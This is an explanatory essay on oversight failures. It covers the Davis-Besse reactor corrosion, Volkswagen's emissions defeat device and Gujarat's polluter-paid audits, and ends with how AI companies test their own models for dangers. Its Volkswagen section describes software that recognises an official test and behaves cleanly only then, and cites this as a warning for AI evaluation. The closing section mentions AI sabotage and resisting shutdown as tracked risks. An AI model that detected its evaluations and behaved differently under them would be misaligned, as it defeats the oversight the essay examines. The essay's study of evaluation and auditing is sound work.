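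The NRC was more worried that a nozzle could break off. A lengthwise crack in a nozzle mostly causes leaks, but a crack running around the nozzle could sever it, and the pressure would then shoot it out of the reactor vessel head. Water would pour from the hole, and if the emergency cooling also failed, the fuel could melt.

### Warnings at other plants

Between November 2000 and April 2001, operators found cracked nozzles at four reactors, three of them at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. Two of the Oconee reactors had cracks running around the nozzle, which are more dangerous. These cracks were precursors for other plants because many reactors had similar nozzles, and cracking depended on how long a reactor had run and at what temperature. The NRC could therefore rank all 69 American reactors of this type by how closely they resembled Oconee. Davis-Besse was one of twelve that already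 had cracks or were highly susceptible. By November 2001, operators had found cracks in all six other reactors from Davis-Besse's manufacturer.

Davis-Besse also had its own warning signs. In 1998 unexplained water loss rose from at most 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8. FirstEnergy repaired a leaking valve the next year, but the loss fell only to between 0.15 and 0.25. Staff had seldom needed to clean the reactor building's air coolers, but between late 1998 and May 2001 they cleared boric acid from them 28 times. Acid clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and rust appeared in the monitors' filters. A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had shown an NRC inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the vessel head. The inspector could not remember them, and told GAO that he would not have thought them significant.

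The leak looked harmless by the NRC's threshold, which allowed one gallon a minute of unexplained loss. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit. The NRC also required a plant to shut down within 36 hours if anyone found a leak in the reactor vessel itself. But such a leak was hard to find at Davis-Besse, because staff had to inspect the vessel head through 18 openings measuring five inches by seven. FirstEnergy had put off improving access for more than ten years, mainly because of the cost.

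### Bargaining over the date

On 3 August 2001 the NRC issued a bulletin asking operators of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December, or to explain why they could safely wait. *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), a review by the agency's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, found that the deadline had no scientific basis. NRC staff had chosen it to give operators five months to use a planned shutdown or arrange an extra one. By November ten of the twelve operators had inspected or agreed to do so in time, and the NRC had given another a short extension because its reactor had been idle for part of the year.

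FirstEnergy wanted to delay the inspection until it shut down the reactor to refuel at the end of March 2002. It claimed its earlier inspections showed the reactor was safe, but the photographs it supplied were too poor to convince the NRC. FirstEnergy's managers also told senior officials about the cost of two shutdowns within a few months, the shortage of specialists and equipment, and the extra radiation workers would receive. They warned that a shutdown might affect the winter electricity supply, much as NAM had warned about gas for heating in Groningen. These difficulties may have been real, but they were not evidence about the condition of the nozzles. The NRC's later official history, *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014), gives only the radiation as FirstEnergy's reason for requesting the delay.

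In November the NRC's staff drafted an order to close the reactor by the end of the year. They then told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked what the company could do to avoid it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February 2002. Until then it would run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke. One NRC official told GAO that the measures were "window dressing". Others saw value in assigning the operator, but later learned that this person would have other duties. The NRC accepted the offer within days. The new date was two days from the midpoint between the NRC's deadline and FirstEnergy's, so it looks more like the result of bargaining than of a calculation about cracks.

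The NRC's staff believed they could not enforce the stop rule without direct proof of a leak. Getting that proof required inspecting the nozzles, and FirstEnergy had to shut down the reactor for the inspection. Because the company controlled when the inspection took place, it could delay the evidence that would have forced it to stop.

### The hole

The reactor shut down on 16 February, and inspectors found cracked nozzles, as expected. On 6 March, a machine repairing one of them moved unexpectedly, and the nozzle tipped over against its neighbour, although sound steel would have held it upright. Workers cleared about 900 pounds of boric acid from the reactor head and by 8 March had found a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel.

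The acid had eaten through the full thickness of the carbon steel, leaving only the stainless steel lining. The carbon steel was 165 millimetres thick according to Nuclear Engineering International, and six inches (about 152 millimetres) according to GAO. The NRC puts the lining's thickness at about 9.5 millimetres, while GAO puts it at less than a third of an inch (about 8.5 millimetres). The lining was not designed to hold back the pressure, and it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking.

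In 2004 the NRC made a preliminary estimate that the head would have lasted another two to thirteen months if the reactor had not been shut down. FirstEnergy's original date was six weeks away, so the reactor would probably have reached it, but perhaps with only about two weeks to spare. An NRC team concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. The seven-week delay was therefore not the main reason the hole became so large. Workers had missed a better chance to stop the corrosion during the shutdown in 2000, when they left some acid on the head because FirstEnergy's restart schedule limited their time.

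### How much the operator's costs mattered

The Inspector General concluded that the decision to let the plant run into 2002 was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. One of the NRC's official goals was to reduce unnecessary burdens on the companies it regulated, so such a decision did not require corruption. The Inspector General also thought the agency had come to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance of safety should have been enough.

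The NRC's chairman replied on behalf of the commissioners in Meserve (2003), *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*. He called the finding about costs incorrect. The expert staff had agreed unanimously, he wrote, that no significant safety concern ruled out waiting the extra weeks, and the cracks turned out to be the size and type they had predicted. The bulletin had always allowed operators to argue for a later date. He thought it unfair to judge a decision about cracks by a hole that nobody knew about at the time.

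Meserve was right about the cracks, but the staff were less united than he suggested. GAO found that some had worried about letting the reactor keep running, and one official had favoured ordering a shutdown. The corrosion was also partly foreseeable. According to an internal NRC memo from 1994, a leaking nozzle could corrode the head, although serious damage was expected to take at least six to nine years. GAO's consultants thought the staff should have expected some corrosion.

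GAO could neither confirm nor refute the charge about money, because the NRC had not kept proper records of its decision and took a year to explain it. This makes it hard to show that anyone knowingly put FirstEnergy's revenue ahead of safety. But the company's costs were a large part of its case for a later inspection, and the NRC moved its date closer to the one the company wanted.

The Inspector General and the commissioners also disagreed about whether the NRC would have closed the plant. The official with authority to sign the order told the Inspector General that he had never intended to issue it, because he lacked the legal basis. Meserve had no doubt that the agency would have issued the order, and he reported that no senior colleague remembered the official raising doubts about it.

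### Two estimates of the risk

Before accepting FirstEnergy's offer, the NRC's staff estimated the risk of waiting. They put the chance that a nozzle would break and cause a serious leak at 1 in 50 a year. FirstEnergy supplied the estimate that such a leak would have a 1 in 370 chance of damaging the reactor core. Multiplying the two gave a risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 a year. For the seven weeks, the staff estimated about 1 in 200,000, although simple proportion gives nearer 1 in 140,000.

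Even the lower figure was ten times the limit suggested in the NRC's guidance for temporarily relaxing a plant's operating rules. Officials defended accepting this risk by saying that the delay was short and that they had accepted higher risks elsewhere. The calculation left out corrosion, and the staff had not worked out how uncertain the result was. GAO's consultants thought that a proper margin of error would have been too wide for the estimate to be very useful.

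The NRC later made a different estimate through its Accident Sequence Precursor Program, which it set up in 1979 to study reactor mishaps that could have led to serious accidents. Analysts enter the failures that happened into a model of the plant and calculate the *conditional core-damage probability*, the chance that enough of the remaining safety equipment would also have failed for the core to be damaged (NRC 1999). Suppose a pipe has broken and either of two pumps could keep the core cool. If each pump has an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the conditional probability is 1 in 10,000.

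When a defect persists, the analysts instead calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. According to Reyes, in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event counts as a precursor if either figure is at least one in a million. For Davis-Besse, NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) gives an increase of 6 × 10⁻³ (about 1 in 170), which is 6,000 times that threshold.

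The two estimates are not directly comparable. The preliminary analysis covered the whole year before the discovery, according to a press notice (NRC, 2004), and included defects in high-pressure pumps and in the system for recirculating water, equipment the plant might have needed if the lining had burst. The real risk must have grown as the hole did, but if it had been spread evenly over the year, seven weeks of it would come to about 1 in 1,300, still some 150 times what the staff had calculated in 2001.

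Programmes like this partly answer Charles Perrow's complaint that investigators study only the systems that fail, because engineers can also learn from a reactor that survived and compare it with hundreds of others. But analysts can include only defects that somebody has found and reported. The final figure for Davis-Besse came nearly three years after the discovery and measured how close the plant had come to disaster, whereas the people making the decision in 2001 had needed a forecast.

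### Penalties

The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay another $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects in return for deferred criminal prosecution. It admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC while arguing that the plant should run beyond 31 December 2001. The NRC staff who weighed FirstEnergy's case in autumn 2001 therefore relied partly on false information.

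In 2007 a jury acquitted one man and convicted two others, David Geisen and Andrew Siemaszko, of concealing facts and making false statements. Geisen and Siemaszko each received three years' probation and a small fine. The NRC had banned Geisen from nuclear work for five years, but its licensing board lifted the ban because the evidence did not show that he knew the information was false. An appeals court nevertheless upheld his conviction.

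By the time the NRC let the reactor restart in March 2004, FirstEnergy had spent about $640 million on repairs, other work and replacement electricity, some nineteen times the fine and settlement combined. An operator that had foreseen this would have shut down early. But in the autumn of 2001, FirstEnergy knew that stopping would cost money and could still hope that it would find nothing serious.

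FirstEnergy later commissioned a new analysis of the corrosion for a dispute with its insurer. According to an NRC document, the analysis concluded that the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks, much faster than FirstEnergy had previously concluded. If so, ordinary inspections could not have caught it. The NRC first heard of the analysis in February 2007, from its own inspectors at the plant. Claims Journal (2007) reports that FirstEnergy had waited three months to notify the agency, and that the agency decided not to fine the company but told it to communicate better.

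### The powers of a mature regulator

The NRC made mistakes, but it had powers that the people warning about Groningen's earthquakes or Nevada's fallout lacked. It could suspend or revoke a reactor's licence. It kept resident inspectors at every operating plant, and operators had to report significant events and give it complete and accurate information. In 2004 it had about 2,900 employees. The industry paid most of the NRC's budget through compulsory fees, so operators could not withdraw its funding when they disliked its conclusions.

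The industry also inspects itself. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its teams include staff from other companies, who can recognise poor practice because they do the same work. INPO grades each plant confidentially, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. Operators have good reason to pressure a careless one, because they share the insurer's losses and an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. INPO's secrecy helps staff speak frankly, but also prevents the public from judging whether the pressure works. Neither INPO nor the insurer stopped the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

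Parts of this system worked in 2001. Within months of the discovery at Oconee, the NRC had warned every similar plant and identified those most at risk, most of which were inspected on time. Under threat of an order, FirstEnergy shut down the Davis-Besse reactor six weeks earlier than it had wanted. After workers found the hole, the company needed the NRC's permission to restart the reactor.

The failures were mainly in noticing and interpreting the signs. Resident inspectors had access to the plant but did not know what the acid and rust meant, and they did not tell specialists who might have. The regional office had vacancies and was busy with plants that had worse reputations. The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it asked fewer questions. In 1999 it closed the office that analysed experience from other reactors, and in 2000 it dropped its inspections of plants' corrosion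 programmes because it rarely did them. This resembles Barry Turner's incubation period, except that FirstEnergy's false statements went beyond misunderstanding.

The NRC's power to close a plant was also weaker in practice than in law. By 2004 it had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once in its 28-year history, in 1987, after it discovered control-room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

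### What changed at other reactors

The NRC ordered the operators of susceptible plants to inspect the surface of the vessel head and to use methods that could detect cracks before they leaked. It trained inspectors to recognise the effects of boric acid, set up a system for sharing experience between plants, and began checking every three years whether operators were keeping their promises. In 2010 one of the required inspections found flaws in 24 nozzles in Davis-Besse's replacement head. This time the acid had not weakened the head, but the NRC made FirstEnergy replace it again the following year.

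Other countries had acted earlier on the same warning signs. France had required extensive inspections at every refuelling, and its operators were replacing reactor vessel heads that showed signs of cracking. Japan had replaced the heads it considered most vulnerable before anyone found cracks in them.

GAO wanted the NRC to look for early signs that safety at a plant was deteriorating, including changes in how managers approached safety. The NRC refused, arguing that this would involve it in running the plants. It also rejected GAO's call for specific guidance on when to order a shutdown, because it thought its existing guidance was sufficient. In October 2002 it had turned down a petition from public interest groups for an independent review of the damage, saying the review would duplicate its own work, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Damage* (2002). However, it made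 FirstEnergy pay an outside organisation to assess the plant every year for five years as a condition of restarting.

### Applying nuclear practice to AI

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) consider nuclear power the most direct of four industrial parallels to frontier AI, because an accident in either could cause more damage than the industry could pay for. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for a nuclear accident at the insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a similar cap could encourage AI companies to adopt strict safety standards, with a federal body to certify them. They also want AI companies to remain responsible when other people misuse their models, as nuclear operators are if poor security lets someone else cause harm.

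They acknowledge that the comparison is with civilian reactors and not with nuclear weapons, that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear, and that compulsory certification would face political opposition. A liability cap also limits what a company pays without limiting the harm. A further difficulty is that liability depends on somebody suffering harm. The hole at Davis-Besse released no radiation, so people living nearby had little to sue for, however close the plant had come to an accident. FirstEnergy paid because a regulator could punish false statements and keep the reactor closed.

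Kierans and colleagues worry that AI companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods without regulators knowing. Resident inspectors would be one answer if they understood what they saw and could get specialists to listen. The precursor programme would be harder to copy. Its analysts can use decades of experience with similar plants to estimate how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable failure rates for AI models, and developers change the models much faster than engineers change reactors.

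AI companies have also borrowed the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace its formal introduction in Britain to the nuclear industry in 1965. They support using it for AI but think AI researchers have copied it badly. In established industries, engineers develop the argument from the first design until they retire the system. Much of the AI work concentrates on release, when a developer may argue that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, not merely because they did not crash in testing.

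They also warn of "paper safety", in which the document becomes a formality that confirms what its writers already wanted to do. FirstEnergy's submissions in the autumn of 2001 were meant to persuade a regulator that a system was safe enough to keep running, which is also the purpose of a formal safety case. FirstEnergy also owned the reactor, held the photographs and wanted the later inspection date.

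## Volkswagen and Gujarat: pollution tests influenced by the polluter

FirstEnergy delayed its inspection and gave its regulator false information. Volkswagen let American regulators test its diesel cars by the official procedure, and the cars passed because their software could detect the test. Factories in Gujarat, in western India, could get a good result more simply because they chose and paid the people who measured their pollution. Economists and the state's regulator ran a randomised experiment to find out whether working under different terms would make those people report more honestly.

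### A test the car could recognise

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to smog. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board limit how much a car may emit. The limit for the cars in this case was 0.07 grams a mile, or 0.043 grams a kilometre. A manufacturer had to meet it in a laboratory test called the FTP-75, in which a driver runs the car on rollers through a set pattern of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust.

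The driving pattern never changes, so regulators can compare one car with another. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes a 31-minute test, in a room between 68 and 86°F, that covers 11 miles with 23 stops and never goes above 56 miles an hour. Two further tests cover hard acceleration and air conditioning, also in fixed patterns on rollers. Officials used rollers even to check cars that had already done 50,000 miles. Cars, unlike heavy vehicles, did not have to meet emissions limits on the road.

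A manufacturer can exploit a fixed test by tuning a car to run cleanly at the speeds and temperatures the test uses. It can also program the car to recognise the test, which need not be difficult because a modern car's computer already monitors its speed and engine. Drivers rarely reproduce the official driving pattern by chance, especially for half an hour without turning the steering wheel.

The EPA found that Volkswagen had programmed its cars to detect an official test and turn the emissions controls fully on only during the test, as Kotrba (2015) reports in *US EPA busts VW on diesel emissions cheat device; VW responds*. Such software is a *defeat device* under American law, which prohibits it.

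Leaving the controls on makes it harder to keep costs down. The Center for Alternative Fuels, Engines and Emissions (CAFEE) at West Virginia University, whose engineers exposed the problem, later explained that designers have to meet the emissions limits while keeping down the cost of the engine, the cost of running it and the number of warranty claims (CAFEE, 2019). One common system sprays a urea solution into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides, and somebody has to keep refilling the tank.

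### Three diesel cars on Californian roads

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had already driven diesel cars around Europe with instruments on board and found that they emitted on average four to seven times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, asked CAFEE to find out how such cars performed in the United States, where the limits were stricter. CAFEE's engineers proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

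The engineers rented two cars and borrowed a third from a private owner. Their report called them Vehicles A, B and C, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two worst, A and B, as Volkswagens. Both had the same two-litre engine, but A stored its nitrogen oxides in a trap that had to clean itself regularly, while B used urea. Vehicle C also used urea, but it was much heavier and had a three-litre engine. The engineers scanned all three cars for faults and found none.

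They then put a portable gas analyser in each car and drove it on some or all of five routes, which included a motorway, three city centres and a mountain road outside Los Angeles. The Air Resources Board also tested cars A and B on rollers at its laboratory. The table gives average nitrogen oxide emissions in grams per kilometre. The legal limit was 0.043.

| | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | Vehicle C |
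|---|---|---|---|
| Official laboratory test | 0.022 | 0.016 | – |
| Los Angeles motorway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| Central Los Angeles | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Mountain road | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| Central San Diego | 1.480 | 0.675 | – |
| Central San Francisco | – | 0.815 | 0.053 |

Thompson and colleagues summarised this as 15 to 35 times the limit for A and 5 to 20 times for B. On the mountain road, A emitted nearly 70 times as much as it had in the laboratory. The engineers also drove B almost 4,000 kilometres, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Its emissions averaged six times the limit, though they met the limit on flat stretches with cruise control on.

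Ordinary differences between a road and a laboratory can't account for these numbers. When the engineers ran the portable analyser alongside the laboratory's own instruments, the readings differed by about 19 per cent over the American test and 5 per cent over the European one. The equipment and the people on board added some 300 kilograms to A and B, which would raise emissions a little. The official test includes a cold start, and a catalyst works badly until it has warmed up. The engineers began all five routes with a warm engine, which should have made emissions lower on the road.

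Vehicle C showed that a diesel car with a urea system could stay near the limit in ordinary traffic. But it reached about ten times the limit on the mountain road, so a high reading outside the laboratory did not by itself prove cheating. Thompson and colleagues accused nobody. They suggested that B's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might be saving urea so that its owner could refill it less often. They took the good laboratory results as further confirmation that A and B were "operating as intended". They probably didn't suspect that Volkswagen intended the cars to control emissions fully only during tests. They also warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. That October, ICCT (2014) published a wider study, which combined their results with European data to cover 15 diesel cars and 97 trips.

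This independent detection cost very little, because anybody can rent a car and drive it on a public road. The readings were so hard to explain away because they could be compared with the same cars' results on the rollers, and the researchers relied on the regulator's laboratory for those results. They also had to wait until the cars were on sale. Volkswagen had been selling cars with the software since the 2009 model year, so people had been breathing the exhaust for about five years.

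### From a puzzling result to a guilty plea

According to CAFEE, the ICCT initiated the work, the university investigated, and the Air Resources Board then carried the work forward. The EPA did not formally accuse Volkswagen until 18 September 2015, sixteen months after the university's report of 15 May 2014. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* announced that the state was also sending the company a compliance letter and that both agencies had opened investigations.

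The road tests alone could not have established an offence. No rule required cars to meet the limit on the road, so the offence was the software, and a university had no power to make Volkswagen explain it. The EPA's first notice covered two-litre diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, which emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. A second notice in November also named Porsche.

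Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 of the cars in the United States, and had lied and obstructed justice to keep the scheme going, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements. It agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and a civil settlement of $1.5 billion, together about $7,300 a car. Six executives and employees faced charges, and the company had to accept an outside monitor. Volkswagen also agreed to further settlements with car owners and dealers, and for environmental clean-up, as DW's *Volkswagen admits guilt in US criminal charges* (2017) reported.

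A week after its first notice, the EPA announced that it would start screening cars for defeat devices. European officials had already considered two tests that would be harder to tune a car for: a laboratory test with a randomly generated driving pattern and a road test with portable instruments. A random pattern prevents the manufacturer from preparing for particular speeds, though a car might still detect that it is on rollers. A road test removes most of the clues that a car is being tested, but its results are less consistent than those from a fixed laboratory pattern. Vehicle A's emissions doubled from one motorway run to the next because the second run met rush-hour traffic and the car was cleaning its soot filter. A regulator who wants realistic readings has to accept some of this variation and set limits that allow for it.

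Shevlane and colleagues cited the Volkswagen scandal as a warning for AI testing. The scandal shows that independent testers are not enough. The regulator's own laboratory passed the two Volkswagens, even though its staff had no reason to favour the company and their readings were correct.

### Factories that hired their own auditors

In Gujarat the readings themselves were often false. The state has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996, when its High Court decided that government inspections were failing to enforce the limits. Each plant chooses and pays an audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons to sample the plant's waste water and chimney gases. The firm sends its report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates about 20,000 plants.

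The court saw the danger in this and added safeguards. Each audit team had to renew its certificate every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and one that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all still regarded the audits as unreliable. The board gave the reports only a cursory review because it did not trust them. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board ignored them.

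Many auditors charged too little to have been taking all the samples. Sampling a textile plant properly cost an estimated 40,000 rupees (about $800), but plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Auditors gained by leaving samples out, because a plant that wanted a particular result had no reason to pay for the measurements.

### The experiment

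With the board's co-operation, the economists tested new terms in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned plants that seemed to need an audit to the new terms or the old ones, then removed the plants that turned out not to need one. This left 473 plants, mostly textile factories, of which 233 were audited under the new terms for two years and 240 under the old ones. Because the assignment was random, the two groups were similar at the outset, and the new terms were the most likely explanation for any later difference.

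The new system had four parts. First, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. Second, they paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover real measurements and leave a small profit. Third, staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random fifth of the readings in the same places with the same methods. Finally, in the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely they had matched these repeat measurements. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees for each audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

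Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants in the old system, whose auditors did not know their readings might be checked. The economists could therefore compare the auditors' reported readings with the plants' emissions under both systems.

### What the repeat measurements revealed

The clearest evidence came from airborne particles, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, and only 7 per cent were above it. When the engineers repeated the measurements, they found 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above the limit.

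Readings can cluster just under a limit without fraud. Plants may clean up only as far as the law requires, or a government under pressure from industry may choose a limit that most plants can just meet. But in either case the engineers' readings would have clustered there too, and they did not. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a figure slightly under the limit than to measure and document a very low one.

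Across eight air and water pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit, compared with about 5 per cent under the new system. Some misreporting continued. Auditors in the new system reported 39 per cent of their particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the repeat measurements.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year, and the economists compared each firm's reports under the two. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit under the new system, which suggests that it did not simply attract more honest people.

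The economists measured pollution at the plants again about six months after the last audits. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant). Nearly all the improvement was in waste water. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose.

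That last result makes sense because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest, which were the most likely to be penalised if their pollution was reported accurately. When its own inspectors found a plant at up to one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 per cent.

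The evidence that the reform made plants cleaner is also weaker than the evidence that it made reports more honest. A few extremely high readings at plants in the old system account for part of the difference, and when the economists capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the effect fell from 0.21 to 0.11. They argue that the high readings are genuine because those plants had bad records and their other samples were also dirty. They acknowledge that their estimate of the reform's benefits, $7,300 a plant at a cost of $1,300, depends on several strong assumptions.

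### Which change made the difference

The plants in the new system got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and repeat measurements all at once, and there were too few plants to test each change separately. The experiment therefore can't establish that auditors tell the truth simply because the polluter no longer pays them.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depended on the others. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can keep the higher fee and go on inventing them, or take a bribe from the plant. If the plant chooses its auditor, a reputation for leniency still brings in work, whatever the checks show. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of proper sampling, an auditor can't do it properly, even if someone else made the appointment. This reasoning about incentives is sensible, but the experiment did not test it.

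There is some evidence on two of the parts. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus for accuracy began in the second. Nothing similar happened at the other plants. Since no plants had the new system without the bonus, something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump, but the timing suggests that the bonus had an effect. Repeat measurements may also improve accuracy without the other parts. In the old system, auditors became more accurate after the engineers had recently checked one of their readings, even though the plants still chose and paid the auditors.

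So a plant might be able to keep hiring its own auditor if someone else checked enough of the readings. Other research suggests that who pays still matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

Under both systems in the experiment, auditors arranged their visits in advance. A plant could switch on its pollution controls or run its boiler more gently on the day, and even an honest auditor would then record a low figure. Volkswagen's cars did the same kind of thing automatically. Paying auditors differently does nothing to stop plants from doing this, and only the unannounced visits could have caught it.

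The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the engineers who repeated the measurements might eventually have colluded with the auditors. About three in ten plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, and these may have included some of the dirtiest. Statistical adjustments for the missing audits left the main findings about the auditors largely unchanged.

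### When experts disagree about the reading

The Gujarat system worked because a second team could measure the same thing. A chemist who samples the same drain by the same method will get a roughly similar figure, allowing for daily changes in the plant's output, and can compare it with a legal limit. When 59 per cent of one set of readings exceed the limit and only 7 per cent of the other do, fabrication is by far the most likely explanation.

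At Pohang, by contrast, competent scientists using different methods disagreed about the size of the same small earthquake. A repeat measurement could not have distinguished dishonesty from an honest disagreement about method. A bonus for accuracy might even do harm in such a case. The Gujarat formula rewarded auditors for agreeing with the engineers, on the assumption that the engineers were right. Where nobody yet knows the right method, it would reward auditors for copying the checker's mistakes and penalise any who had found a better one.

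Random assignment also requires enough interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were working in the first year, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it could use. Shevlane and colleagues found no such abundance of auditors for AI models in 2023. Auditors may also need a long time to understand a client with a complicated business, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to such clients for several years at a time.

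"Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors", a study of pollution audits in Gujarat, reports that the audited party hired its own auditor in every market its researchers knew of. When the United States reformed the auditing of public companies in 2002, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress left that out of the law.

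## How AI companies measure their own models

A factory in Gujarat could choose who measured its smoke, but the government set the legal limit. An AI company sets the limits for its own models in its safety framework, and its own staff do much of the testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examines the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. California's SB-53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

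Before a company tests whether its newest model could help someone make a biological weapon, it has to decide that this danger deserves a test, how much help would be too much, how hard testers should try to get that help from the model, which version to test, and when. Afterwards, it decides what to publish and whether to act on the results.

### Which dangers count

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions that a danger must meet to be among those the company tracks most closely. There must be a plausible route from the model's ability to the harm. Testers must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, meaning that people could not have caused it with the tools of 2021. And it must be immediate or impossible to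 remedy.

OpenAI says three areas meet all five conditions: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It measures its models' abilities in these areas at each major release. It puts several other abilities, such as helping to build nuclear weapons or resisting shutdown, in a second group that it promises to research and review from time to time.

The condition about measurement is reasonable, since a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. But it also means a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure gets less testing, however large it is. The last condition gives sudden harms priority over slow ones. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) describes harms that build up over months, such as dependence on an AI companion, and argues that developers test their models with a typical adult user in mind. OpenAI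 handles many lesser harms outside this framework, so their absence from the list does not mean the company ignores them.

Companies also set thresholds for different risks. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February sets four: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems, and one for automated research. None specifically covers cyberattacks, the field in which OpenAI later gave a model its highest danger rating. Anthropic says it deals with other risks under separate policies. Still, two companies with equally capable models could follow their frameworks faithfully and issue different warnings.

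Most of the twelve companies do little to find dangers that are not already on their lists, and Stelling and colleagues gave most of them scores near zero for commitments to do so.

### Thresholds made of words

A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold for biological weapons, High, if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means the testers compare the novice using the model with the same novice using only the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the upper threshold, Critical, if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without human help when connected to laboratory equipment.

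The operators at Basel and Pohang had to compare an earthquake's magnitude with a numerical threshold. Scientists could dispute the magnitude, as they did at Pohang, but everyone knew the threshold. An AI tester has to decide whether a model's help is "meaningful", and people can disagree about that even when they agree on every test result.

When Anthropic (2026) announced its new policy, it acknowledged that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models could now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial with real participants, which might have settled the matter, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by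 the time they finish.

Anthropic had similar trouble with its threshold for automated AI research. In February, Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy updates page that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

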